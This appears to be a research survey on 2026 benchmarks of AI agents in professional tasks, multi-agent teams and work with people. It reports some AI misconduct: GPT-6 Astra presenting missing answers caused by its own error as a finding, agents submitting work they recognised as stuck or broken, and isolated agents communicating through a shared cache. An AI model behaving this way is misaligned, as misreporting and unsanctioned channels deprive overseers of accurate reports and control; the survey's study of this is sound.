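In October 2026 Epoch AI published *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), a test of six leading models on five kinds of work that its staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and the researchers judged the output by the standards they apply to colleagues. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

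All of the work would still have needed revision or been rejected if an employee had submitted it. The models did better on coding and data analysis than on work that calls for judgement. For example, Astra set the output limit too low in a pilot experiment, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing. Correcting the limit would take a minute, but a manager who trusted the report might have published a false result. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch AI's house style but produced a crowded chart, whereas the organisation's designer drew a simple one.

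Epoch AI had removed basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and staff now partly automate that step. If it had stayed in, Fable 5.1 would probably have done one task to an employee's standard instead of none. Dropping tasks once agents can do them makes agents look less ready than they are. Hong and colleagues expect agents to become capable of more tasks, and people to hand those tasks over when that happens. The test covered only five kinds of work at one research organisation, so it cannot show how fast this will happen elsewhere.

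### Professional tasks with automatic scoring

Agents do better at professional work when a program can check it. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) draws on more than 250 industry experts for over 1,000 tasks in 55 fields, from insurance-style calculations to engineering and medicine. When it appeared in June, agents fully completed, on average, less than 1% of the tasks in its hardest tier.

The current public version of Agents' Last Exam has 122 tasks, such as laying out a circuit board, finding the cause of a failing payment system, or computing legal fees from a billing register. A program compares each result with a hidden reference. The scores below, from late November, come from Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*.

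| Model | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 45.9% | 77.4% |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | 43.4% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 71.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | 48.4% |

Only four tasks separate the top four models, and Gemini 4 Carbon averaged 58% of the credit on the tasks it did not complete. The June figure of under 1% was an average over many agents on the hardest tasks alone, so the jump to 45.9% does not measure progress. A better baseline is GPT-5.6 Sol, which completed 15 fewer tasks than Astra. Developers can also train on the public tasks. The organisers keep private ones for the official ranking and plan to replace the public set about every six months.

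Scores are lower on some narrower tests that Snorkel AI also lists. MBABench 2.0 has 101 tasks in which agents build financial models in spreadsheets. Astra passed 15.8% of them in the Codex harness and 7.9% in ChatGPT, so the choice between two products from the same company could halve a firm's success rate.

*OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 100 tasks, each with an estimated price, chosen from 1,715 requests by office workers in China. On average, a task takes a person 2.32 hours and has an estimated price of $6.86. A program gives points for completed requirements and deducts points for damage that the user would have to repair. The models tested included GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The best model scored 17.91, and the human workers scored 27.79. All the models were faster and cheaper than people, but human work was priced at only about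 $3 an hour, so the savings are small and a lengthy repair could cancel them. The low human score suggests that the scoring is severe, so 17.91 does not mean that the best model did only 18% of the work.

In November 2026 OpenAI published results from a test of everyday tasks, most of which people do without pay. The company surveyed about 4,000 people and asked about 100 users to write tasks, supply the personal details they would give an assistant, and set the criteria for success. The users had to show that they knew what a good answer looked like. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*, GPT-6 Astra scored 80% overall and GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scored 49.3%. Astra scored 93.1% on finding a kindergarten after a move and 98% on organising volunteers before a flood. OpenAI designed the test and ran it on its own models,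 so the results need independent replication. The criteria may also miss faults that a user would notice, as the checklists did in the early trials for the Remote Labor Index.

### The rest of a freelancer's job

In all these tests, the agent starts with work that someone has already found, described and agreed to pay for. The freelancers who supplied projects for the Remote Labor Index had completed an average of 89 earlier jobs on Upwork, and clients use that kind of record to decide whom to hire. An agent with no record would have to win its first client some other way, perhaps by charging very little. Some companies have let agents run small businesses, where the agents have to find customers.

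The test involves no negotiation because the briefs are complete. The professionals who had finished the projects provided the instructions and files, and answered the researchers' questions when something was unclear. This removed the ambiguity that a freelancer would normally settle with the client, along with any argument over the price or what counts as an extra. Mazeika and colleagues also excluded work that depends on dealing with a client or a team, such as tutoring and project management, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking.

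Tests that leave out revision may score agents too low or too high. An agent that takes criticism well might produce an acceptable design on the second attempt if the client could say that the ring in the first one looks clumsy. Another agent might lose track of earlier decisions over three weeks of changes. Newer tests have begun to address this. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) uses connected assignments in which experience from one can help with the next. It also describes another test, ClawMark, in which the agent's files and services change between the days of a job.

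Liability could decide whether an agent is worth using even when its success rate is high. Suppose a designer charges $200 for a floor plan and an agent costs $50, but one in 100 of the agent's plans contains an unnoticed error that leads the client to order $20,000 of kitchen units that do not fit. The expected loss is $200 per plan, more than the $150 saved. Designers make such mistakes too, but a client can claim against the designer or the designer's insurer. When an agent makes the mistake, the client bears the loss unless the company that sold the service has agreed to cover it.

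## Experiments on agents working with other agents

Most of the tests described so far give each task to a single agent. Developers also put several agents on one task, because the agents can work on different parts at the same time, together hold more material than fits in one context window, and check one another's results. A team usually uses more computation than a single agent, so a fair comparison gives both the same amount.

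### Four arrangements and what they cost

Suppose a firm has 400 supplier invoices to reconcile by the end of the day. It could give 100 each to four independent agents, which never communicate, and join their results. It could use an orchestrator, an agent that hands out batches to workers and combines what they return. It could let four agents work as peers and message one another, for example to ask whether a supplier has changed its prices. Or the agents could share files or a task board, where each claims a batch, posts what it learns and reads what the others post. Many systems mix these arrangements.

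Independent agents need the least coordination, but nothing stops two of them from treating the same supplier differently. An orchestrator with n workers has n lines of communication, but every result passes through one model with a limited context window. A group of n peers has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. A shared board needs one connection per agent, but if every agent posts one note and reads everyone else's, the team reads notes n(n − 1) times.

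| Agents | Possible pairs | Readings if everyone reads every note |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 16 | 120 | 240 |
| 1,024 | 523,776 | 1,047,552 |

Each note an agent reads takes up context that it could have used for its own work. Notes also go unsent, unread or misunderstood. In *s3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) consider a team of n agents in which one needs a fact from each of the others. If each transfer succeeds independently with probability q, the agent gets every fact with probability qⁿ⁻¹. At q = 95%, that is 86% of the time in a team of four and 46% in a team of 16. The probabilities multiply as they do with compounding errors, and the same qualification applies, because an agent that notices a missing fact can ask again.

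### One budget, five arrangements

Many comparisons between teams and single agents are unfair to the single agent. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) repeat a warning from Ao and colleagues that if the team also gets more tools or retrieved text, its better score may come from the extra information. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov had Claude Opus 4.6 forecast 100 prediction-market questions under five arrangements with the same tools and prompts. No two arrangements differed significantly after they corrected for the number of comparisons, though the experiment could detect only a large difference with 100 questions.

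Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran a much larger comparison. They tested five arrangements: a single agent, independent agents, peers, an orchestrator with workers, and a hybrid in which the workers could also message one another. Every arrangement had the same tools, task prompts and maximum number of reasoning rounds in total, so each member of a team got fewer rounds than an agent working alone. The current version of the paper covers 260 configurations, from nine models and six benchmarks. The models, which include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are about a year older than the best ones of late 2026.

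| Type of work | One agent | Orchestrator with workers | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

Across all teams and benchmarks, the average change was −0.3%. The worst result was for independent agents in Minecraft, where success fell by 70%, to 17.0%.

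The records of individual runs help explain the spread. A single agent researching a merger searched one source after another and never looked widely enough. For the same task, an orchestrator assigned the news and regulation to one worker, the company's official filings to another and the effect on operations to a third, then combined their findings. In Minecraft, one agent can craft a wall in three steps: look up the recipe, place the blocks and craft. The orchestrator split this among three workers, one of which checked an inventory that all of them could already see. Each step had to wait for the previous one, so the team saved no time, and it used much of its budget on messages.

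Kim and colleagues suggest that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45% of the tasks. Their results fit this rule loosely. On office tasks, where a single agent succeeded 62.9% of the time, adding peers raised success to 66.4%. Adding an orchestrator lowered success on command-line tasks, even though a single agent's success rate there was below the threshold. The statistical model behind the rule explains 37% of the variation in results it was not fitted to, but a version that uses only the language model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%. The full version is more useful for choosing between arrangements of agents, since it identified the best one for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 54% for a model based on ability alone.

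The study also reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under an orchestrator. These figures are estimates, based on the text the agents generated, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents. On the four benchmarks with the most tasks, for example, single agents failed 53% of the time and independent agents 63%.

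Kim and colleagues also made the independent agents unusually easy to outperform, because the program that joined their outputs did not compare them or take a vote. The 17.2 figure is a reason to check the agents' outputs before combining them, but it is weak evidence of how often a firm would receive a wrong result.

Token use differed even when the number of rounds was equal. Kim and colleagues put the teams' token budgets (the amount of text the models process) at 1.6 to 6.2 times a single agent's for the same performance, with the hybrid team's budget the largest.

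### Failures between agents

Researchers had been cataloguing failures in such teams since at least 2025, when Cemri and colleagues published *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* According to *ToMAS* (Ishfaq and Melo, 2026), their catalogue draws on 1,642 annotated runs from seven frameworks for building agent teams and distinguishes 14 types of failure.

The types fall into three groups. Some failures come from the system's design, such as when the developer leaves an agent's role unclear. Others come from misalignment between agents, such as when two agents work from different versions of the facts. The rest come from inadequate checking of the result. According to Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's summary, 79% of the failures came from specification and coordination problems, not from the limits of the underlying models. That share depends on how the annotators attributed the failures, since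 a better model might have coped with an unclear role.

Misalignment is also a broad label. Ishfaq and Melo tried to turn each of 242 runs with that label into a clear question about what one agent should have understood about another, and succeeded for only 39. In one of these, a coding agent wrote a time as hours and minutes in a field that accepts only a whole hour from 0 to 23, and the agent testing the schedule should have checked the format first. In many of the remaining 203, they found no partner whose knowledge or role the agent had clearly misjudged. Some of what annotators call misalignment may be ordinary trouble with tools or protocols.

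### The price of splitting information

To measure how much worse agents perform as a team, researchers need to give the same problem to one agent with all the information and to several agents that each have part of it. A catalogue of failed runs doesn't provide this comparison.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SILO-BENCH*, did this with 30 computing tasks and teams of 2 to 100. Each agent holds an equal share of the data and has to submit the answer to the whole problem. In the easiest tasks the team might look for the largest number that any agent holds, and in the hardest it might have to sort everyone's numbers into one list. With SR as the success rate, the formula for a team of k agents is

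coordination cost = 1 − SR(k agents)/SR(1 agent).

If a model succeeds 80% of the time alone and 60% in a pair, pairing lowers its success rate by a quarter (1 − 0.60/0.80 = 25%).

Pairs of agents running OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B lost between 15% and 49%. With 50 agents, the loss on the two harder kinds of task reached 80–100%. DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of the three open models tested, averaged 36.9% success across all team sizes and tasks. None of its teams of 50 or more solved the hardest kind of task. All three models date from 2025, so newer ones may well lose less.

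Liu and colleagues conclude that agents gather the information they need but fail to combine it. They base this on DeepSeek's results on the easiest tasks, where its partial score was 88% and its success rate was 62%. The inference is plausible but uncertain, because the partial score on those tasks counts agents whose answers are close to the truth, and an agent that never heard from one teammate could also come close.

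Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, looked more closely at the conversation between agents. They took 32 kinds of puzzle that a single agent can usually solve and split the information in each between two copies of the same model. The collaboration tax is a single agent's score with all the information minus the pair's score. To keep the comparison fair, the single agent could revise its answer once, since a pair reconsiders its answer whenever a message arrives. The researchers ran every puzzle 50 times with each of 11 models.

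The weakest models succeeded roughly half as often in pairs as they did alone, while the strongest declined much less. All 11 models declined most on spatial puzzles, such as tracing a path when the two agents may number the squares differently.

Sun and colleagues found that failed conversations broke down at four stages: grounding, querying, integration and re-derivation. In the furniture invoice example, suppose one agent sees only the invoice, for 40 chairs, and its partner sees only the order, for 36. Grounding fails if the first agent asserts that the firm ordered 40, which neither document supports. Querying fails if the first agent never asks how many chairs the order lists. Integration fails if the agents decide on an answer without comparing the two quantities and prices. Re-derivation fails if one agent reports an overcharge of $480 and the other accepts it without redoing the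 calculation.

Adding one instruction to the prompt for each stage recovered about 38% of the loss (95% interval roughly 24–52%). On spatial puzzles, nearly all of the gain disappeared without the instruction to recompute. So part of the loss comes from poor conversational habits that a developer can correct by editing the prompt. The larger part remained, though. The experiments also used pairs of agents solving artificial puzzles, so the result may not carry over to bigger teams or office work.

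Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored lower when paired with a weaker model, GPT-4.1 nano. It scored 0.87 without GPT-4.1 nano and 0.73 with it. GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.35 without Sonnet, so the mixed pair's score was much closer to the stronger model's than to the weaker model's.

### Coordination in an open world

In these puzzles the agents only exchange facts. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, June 2026) introduced ALEM, a survival game in which agents also have to divide roles and time their actions. Some rocks break only if two agents strike them in the same turn. Other jobs require one agent to start and a teammate to finish within a few turns. The game generates new requirements for each session, so a team can't memorise them.

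Thirteen models averaged about 6% of the possible reward on the game's hardest setting. The game scores ordinary progress and coordinated achievements separately, and models that did well on one did not always do well on the other. GPT-5.4 earned 11.8% of the ordinary reward but only 4.2% of the coordination reward. Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 13.8% of the ordinary reward and 17.5% of the coordination reward, and its coordination score nearly matched that of game-playing agents trained on a billion steps. Removing communication hurt coordination more than removing memory or reasoning did.

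The maximum is very hard to reach, so 6% is a better result than it looks. Three of the researchers played one two-hour session on the same setting and scored 22.1%, although they completed only 455 of the 10,000 available steps. Each agent also saw only its last eight observations and actions, along with a private notepad and messages from teammates, so a harness with better memory might raise the scores.

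### Teams trained to cooperate

None of the models in those tests had trained with the teammates they were given. Jha and colleagues asked whether small models could learn teamwork through reinforcement learning. Their method, s³, trains four copies of a model at once and gives all four the same reward if any of them finds the answer. The agents have no roles or leader, and each decides when to send or read messages.

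In one task, every agent receives a secret number and the team has to return all the numbers in order. Teams trained with s³ succeeded 93% of the time. When Jha and colleagues rewarded each agent only for its own correct list, teams succeeded 13% of the time. Sending a number helps only the sender's teammates, so these agents learned to withhold their own numbers and wait for the others'.

The other task is to find an exit among 27 rooms at the far ends of a maze. A single agent can succeed at this, so the team has to beat a strong baseline in which several agents trained to search alone each make an attempt, and the group succeeds if any of them gets out. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of N independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If an agent succeeds 30% of the time, four attempts would therefore have a 76% chance of at least one success, without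 any messages between agents.

Teams of six agents trained with s³ beat the best of six solo attempts by about seven percentage points, with the same training budget and the same allowance of text per agent. The largest advantage at any team size was 9.4 points. The agents claimed different branches of the maze and reported dead ends, and their searches overlapped in nearly half as many rooms as those of teams trained without messaging. With four agents, the advantage over solo attempts was not statistically significant after correction. The advantage shrank with many agents, because when enough agents search independently, one of them will nearly always find the exit.

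This is the clearest evidence in this section that the benefits of communication itself can outweigh its overhead. It comes from two toy tasks, models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, and a single training run per condition. The number-sorting teams kept a large advantage with up to 12 agents but struggled with 16, as the formula for lost messages predicts. If the result holds for large models, some of the collaboration tax comes from a lack of practice, and developers could reduce it through training.

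### A thousand agents on one program

Microsoft researchers tested much larger teams on a task closer to real work. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agensh*, describe a harness with no orchestrator, in which up to 1,024 agents write one program together. Each agent reads the state of the project, announces the part it intends to write, writes and tests it, and merges it into the shared version. Agents also post findings, including failed approaches, which the others can look through with a search tool.

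Agents had six hours to rebuild existing software from scratch without the internet. On the five hardest programs in a benchmark of 200, one GPT-5.6 Sol agent passed an average of 19.3% of the tests. Eight agents working together passed 20.7%, 32 passed 26.5% and 128 passed 28.8%. On pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats, the score rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024.

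Larger teams also developed some division of labour, although every agent had the same instructions. In the pandoc project, some agents came to specialise in merging other agents' code. In another project, one agent found a case that broke a contribution several others had already approved. The others withdrew their approval, the author fixed the fault, and they reviewed it again. Cemri and colleagues often found this kind of checking missing.

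These results show that agents can share a large project without an orchestrator, which readers might have doubted after the losses on Silo-Bench. Software suits this arrangement well because an agent can work on one part of a program without knowing most of the others, and tests catch many of the mistakes.

However, the larger teams also used more computing, because Zhan and colleagues gave every team the same six hours. Eight agents barely improved on one. On pandoc, 128 agents passed 30% of the tests within half an hour, after up to 64 hours of combined work. A single agent took between two and six hours to reach that level, less than a tenth of the large team's combined time. A firm facing a deadline may still be better off with the large team.

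### Coordination without instructions

In all of these experiments, the agents knew that they had teammates. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) at Tampere University in Finland tested agents that were not told about each other. Each group had four agents, which shared one place to store notes. Each agent had a short arithmetic problem and a prompt that presented the store as part of its own workspace and mentioned no other agents.

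Two of the agents each had half of a problem. In one run, the first had to add up the digits of 861298 (34) and the second the digits of 659838 (39). Each also had to report the product of the two sums, 1,326, but neither had the other's number. GPT-6 Astra's agents looked in the store, found it empty and saved their own results. When they looked again, each found the missing value under the name its task had used for it and multiplied the two sums.

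Abrahamsson and colleagues found that at least one GPT-6 Astra agent read another's note in all 50 runs. When they deleted the instruction to "check your workspace again before submitting", this happened in only 1 of 50 runs, because the agents checked the workspace only at the start, before anyone had written anything. A second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol and got the same two counts. Giving each agent a private store reduced the number of runs in which both agents reached the right answer from 49 to 0 in one version of the experiment and from 47 to 0 in the other.

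How often agents read one another's notes varied widely among the other models. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 agents did so in every valid run of the original version, Claude Sonnet 5 agents in 2 of 50, and Gemini 3.1 Pro agents in none. The models differed mainly in whether their agents wrote down intermediate results, since nearly every group that could see a note read it. Results also depended on wording. With the second researcher's phrasing of the tasks and instructions, both of GPT-6 Astra's agents reached the right answer in only 13 of 50 runs.

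The experiment counts any reading of another agent's note as "coordination", even though the reader may have mistaken the note for part of its own workspace. It doesn't show that any agent wrote a note for another to find. But information did pass between agents that nobody had told to cooperate, as it did in July 2026 when OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents found one another through a shared cache. Abrahamsson and colleagues advise developers to treat any shared storage as a communication channel, and to separate and log it. The effect also disappears too easily for developers to rely on it when they want agents to cooperate.

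### When more agents help

More agents help most when a job divides into largely independent parts and someone can check the combined result with little effort. Financial research and large programs meet these conditions reasonably well. A single invoice does not, because its few documents fit easily into one agent's context, and splitting them between agents only makes it more likely that a fact will be lost.

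The firm with 400 invoices is in a better position because most of the invoices are unrelated. Independent agents could probably do nearly all the work. A shared list of facts, such as a supplier's new prices, would save them from asking the office manager the same question four times, and a final check could look for suppliers that two agents had treated differently. Letting all the agents talk to each other would probably cost more than the added accuracy is worth.

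It is less clear whether very large teams are worth their cost when there is no deadline. The six-hour run with 128 agents should be compared with one agent working for up to 768 hours, and with the best of 128 separate attempts. Jha and colleagues made the second kind of comparison, but with tiny models in a maze. For current models on real projects, the evidence for large teams is mainly that they get more done by a deadline.

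## Experiments on agents working with people

An agent that works with people, such as customers or office managers, has to cope with vague requests and late answers, because a developer can rewrite only the agent's prompt. When two agents misunderstand each other, the developer can rewrite both prompts.

In the invoice example, the agent has to infer what the firm means by "resolving" a discrepancy, ask the office manager about the extra chairs, and stay within its permissions even if it finds a way around them. While it waits for her answer, it should report that the invoice is still unresolved. If no answer comes, it should hand the job back with its findings so that the clerk doesn't have to start again.

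Agents can also fail by asking too often. Suppose a question takes three minutes of the manager's time and a wrong entry takes 40 minutes to fix. Asking then saves time on average only if the agent's best guess has more than a 7.5% chance of being wrong (3/40), so the agent needs a reasonable estimate of how reliable its guesses are.

### Serving a simulated customer

In *τ-bench* (2024), an agent serves the customers of an invented shop or airline. It has tools for reading and changing the company's database, and a written policy it must follow. A second language model plays the customer, using instructions the agent can't see about who the customer is and what they want. The instructions and the policy together allow only one correct outcome, and a program checks whether the final database matches that outcome.

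This check catches an agent that grants a refund the policy forbids, so it partly measures whether agents stay within their authority. It misses violations that the database doesn't record. For example, an agent can pass after processing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which the policy requires.

Later versions are harder. In the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, the customer can also operate the system (*MUA-RL*, 2025), so the agent has to guide the customer through part of the repair. In March 2026, Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released *𝜏³-Bench*, which added a bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents. To handle a disputed payment, the agent may have to find the right policy, freeze the card, open the dispute and issue a temporary credit, in that order.

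When the banking tasks were released, the best model, GPT-5.2, succeeded on about 25% of them, and on about 40% when it was given exactly the documents it needed, so finding the rules was only part of the difficulty. The best score has since doubled. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%, with Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 less than a point behind. On τ-bench's older tasks, the best text agents reach about 85%. Voice agents are catching up, and Sierra reports that their best score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026.

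### Success on every attempt

A company that gets the same request from thousands of customers needs an agent that handles it correctly every time. τ-bench measures this with pass^k, which, as *Learning on the Job* (2026) defines it, counts a task only if the agent solves it in all k independent trials. If the agent solves task i with probability pᵢ, then

pass^k = the average of pᵢᵏ over all tasks.

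Two agents can each succeed in half of their single trials but differ widely in pass^4, the chance of solving a task in all four trials. An agent that always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^4 of 50%, while one with an even chance on every task has a pass^4 of about 6%. A single-trial score of 51.3% is compatible with a pass^4 of anything from 7% to 51%, so a bank would want to know the pass^4 as well.

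Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) found in *τ-Knowledge* that reliability on the banking tasks fell sharply over repeated trials. Some models with lower single-trial scores were much more consistent than higher-scoring ones. On METR's software tasks, by contrast, repeated attempts mostly ended the same way. One reason for the difference may be that the simulated customer in the banking tasks words the request differently each time.

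### Real customers

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced τ-bench's simulated customer with 451 people, who role-played all 165 original tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better in most cases with language models as customers, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time.

Simulated customers are easier to serve than real ones. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's when it played the customer. A person might ask for help with a return and give only a first name, whereas a simulator tends to supply the full name, email address and order number at once, so the agent doesn't have to ask. Simulators were also more polite and complained less when something went wrong.

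The people in the study often disagreed with the database check. They rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check as successful, and about a third of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. The check isn't necessarily wrong in all of these cases, since a customer can be happy with a refund that the policy forbids. Some of the original tasks also contain errors, which Sierra has since corrected in τ³-bench.

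A simulator can make an agent look worse as well as better. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and varied the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate on the shop tasks ranged from 67% to 76%. They then had people play the customer on 18 of the tasks. On tasks where the agent had failed all five simulated trials, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time. Chance explains some of the first result, because an agent may fail five times on a task it can sometimes do. Chance is a less likely explanation for the second result.

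An average success rate can also hide differences between groups of users. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was nearly 19 percentage points, though only 22 people in that age group spoke African American Vernacular English. The agent was an old model, and newer ones may serve the two groups more equally, but a test with one simulated customer would not show whether they do.

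### Asking for missing information

τ-bench gives the agent a customer who will answer questions, but it does not score the questions. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 300 programming and database tasks that leading models could usually solve, and removed or confused three to five necessary facts in each. One task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in a set of races without saying how quick is quick. Agents can put questions to a simulated colleague, a language model that reveals a missing fact only if the question targets it.

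Most of the gaps become visible only during the work, so an agent that asks all its questions at the start would miss them. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had to ask its questions from the task description alone.

Trinh and colleagues score the questions with Ask-F1. Precision P is the share of questions that target a real gap, recall R is the share of gaps that the agent resolves by asking, and

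Ask-F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. Trinh and colleagues also report pass@3, the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. The table shows their pass@3 results from April 2026, first when the agent was given every fact and then when it had to ask.

| Model | Database, all facts | Database, must ask | Software, all facts | Software, must ask |
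|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

Newer models do far better. In June, Claude Opus 4.7 had the top score, 27.7%, on Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. By late October, Scale Labs listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7%, Muse Spark 1.3 at 66.9% and GPT-6 Astra at 65.3%. These figures are apparently pass@3 (at least one success in three attempts) for both kinds of task combined. If so, Astra's success rate on a single attempt is between 30% and 65%, and an employer usually gives an agent one attempt. Developers can also train on the 200 public tasks. Meta, which makes the Muse models, bought a 49% stake in Scale AI in 2025, so a repeat of the test by someone else would help.

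An agent that asks good questions doesn't necessarily do good work. Scale Labs' October results also add newer models to the Remote Labor Index, where the briefs are complete and agents have nothing to ask. Astra's automation rate there is 20.8%, and the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reaches 21.25%.

The harness has a large effect on how much an agent asks. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on HiL-Bench tasks in commercial products, some of which discourage or prevent questions once the agent has started implementing its plan. With default settings, GPT-5.5 in Codex had a pass@3 of 7%. This rose to 53% when the researchers added a tool for asking questions and told the agent that it would fail if it didn't ask. Similar changes raised Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code from 3% to only 15%. Claude Code was more inclined to infer an answer from the existing code, and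 forbidding this helped it more than demanding questions did. These results are good evidence for Feng and his coauthors' view that autonomy is partly a design decision. Even with the best settings, though, both agents did much worse than they could with full information.

Models can also learn when to ask for missing information. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B with a reward of 0.3 for each useful question, a penalty of 0.1 for each useless or repeated one, and a bonus for the share of gaps found. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on either database or software tasks also improved its questions on the other kind. This training relied on a program that compared each question with a list of what was missing, and ordinary requests don't come with such a list. Every HiL-Bench task has something missing, so the test can't show whether an agent that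 has learned to ask would ask needless questions when a request was already complete.

Agents were poor at returning work they could not finish. In 45% of the Claude Opus 4.6 failures that a model judge classed as alignment problems, the agent recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway. GPT-5.5 often submitted work in Codex despite visible errors. The recipient may not know that anything is wrong. HiL-Bench scores only the agent's questions and the final result, so an agent that honestly returns an unfinished task gets no more credit than one that submits a bad guess. A developer who trains for a higher score therefore has little reason to teach the agent to stop when it is stuck.

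### User accounts of GPT-6.2 Astra

In November 2026 many users of GPT-6.2 Astra complained that the model, though very capable, kept misreading what they wanted. Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected users' reactions on his blog, thezvi, concluded that it has very high intelligence and very low wisdom. One user said it finished a mathematics project that he and Claude Opus 5.5 had worked on for two months. At Every, a company whose 30 employees try new models on their own work, nobody who tested Astra switched back to it, and the company's programmers found that it stopped too soon when building whole applications. Several people had another model give Astra its instructions and check its work so that they didn't have to deal with it themselves. Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had more to do on making the models "nice to work with".

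These anecdotes come from people who chose to comment, and satisfied users have less reason to do so. Some commenters had no complaints. One commenter thought Astra had worse judgement than the leading Claude models but wrote more clearly, and still used Astra for most work.

The relevant measurements count against the users' complaint about Astra, but the complaint could be right even if the measurements are accurate. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that Mowshowitz quotes, gave GPT-6.2 Astra an alignment score of 37.6%, four times the previous best, largely because it asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data in healthcare and insurance tasks. But an agent can ask permission to send a letter that its user never wanted. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was among the three best models on HiL-Bench, which tests whether an agent notices a missing fact but not whether it understands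 the purpose of a request. A direct test would give several models the same loosely worded requests and have the people who wrote them judge the results without knowing which model produced each one.

### Developers with and without AI

Between February and June 2025, METR tried to measure whether people get more done with an agent than without one, which tests of single skills don't show. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks in their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The result surprised many people, but it describes early-2025 tools used by developers who knew their code very well.

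A second trial began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that AI reduced the original developers' time by 18%, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. It reduced the new developers' time by 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect, and METR considers both results unreliable.

METR had trouble running its experiment because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Another completed none of the tasks on which METR had prohibited AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

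This kind of selection can hide most of an effect. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on half of a developer's work and 60% on the other half, so that the true saving is 35%. If the developer submits only tasks from the first half, METR will measure 10%.

METR therefore thinks the true saving was probably larger than its estimates. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), starts from an overall speedup of about 6% and reaches 20% by filling in the missing tasks and developers with assumptions deliberately chosen to favor a high estimate. Other problems are harder to correct. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, which makes it hard to define the time spent on one task. Some also chose different tasks because they had AI, and saving time on work they would otherwise have skipped is worth less than it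 appears.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest that recent models cause "material acceleration". This is plausible, but the evidence comes more from interviews and developers' refusal to give up the tools than from measured times. Their refusal is weak evidence of speed, since they may also prefer AI for making work less tedious. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, as well as trials in which every developer does the same fixed tasks.

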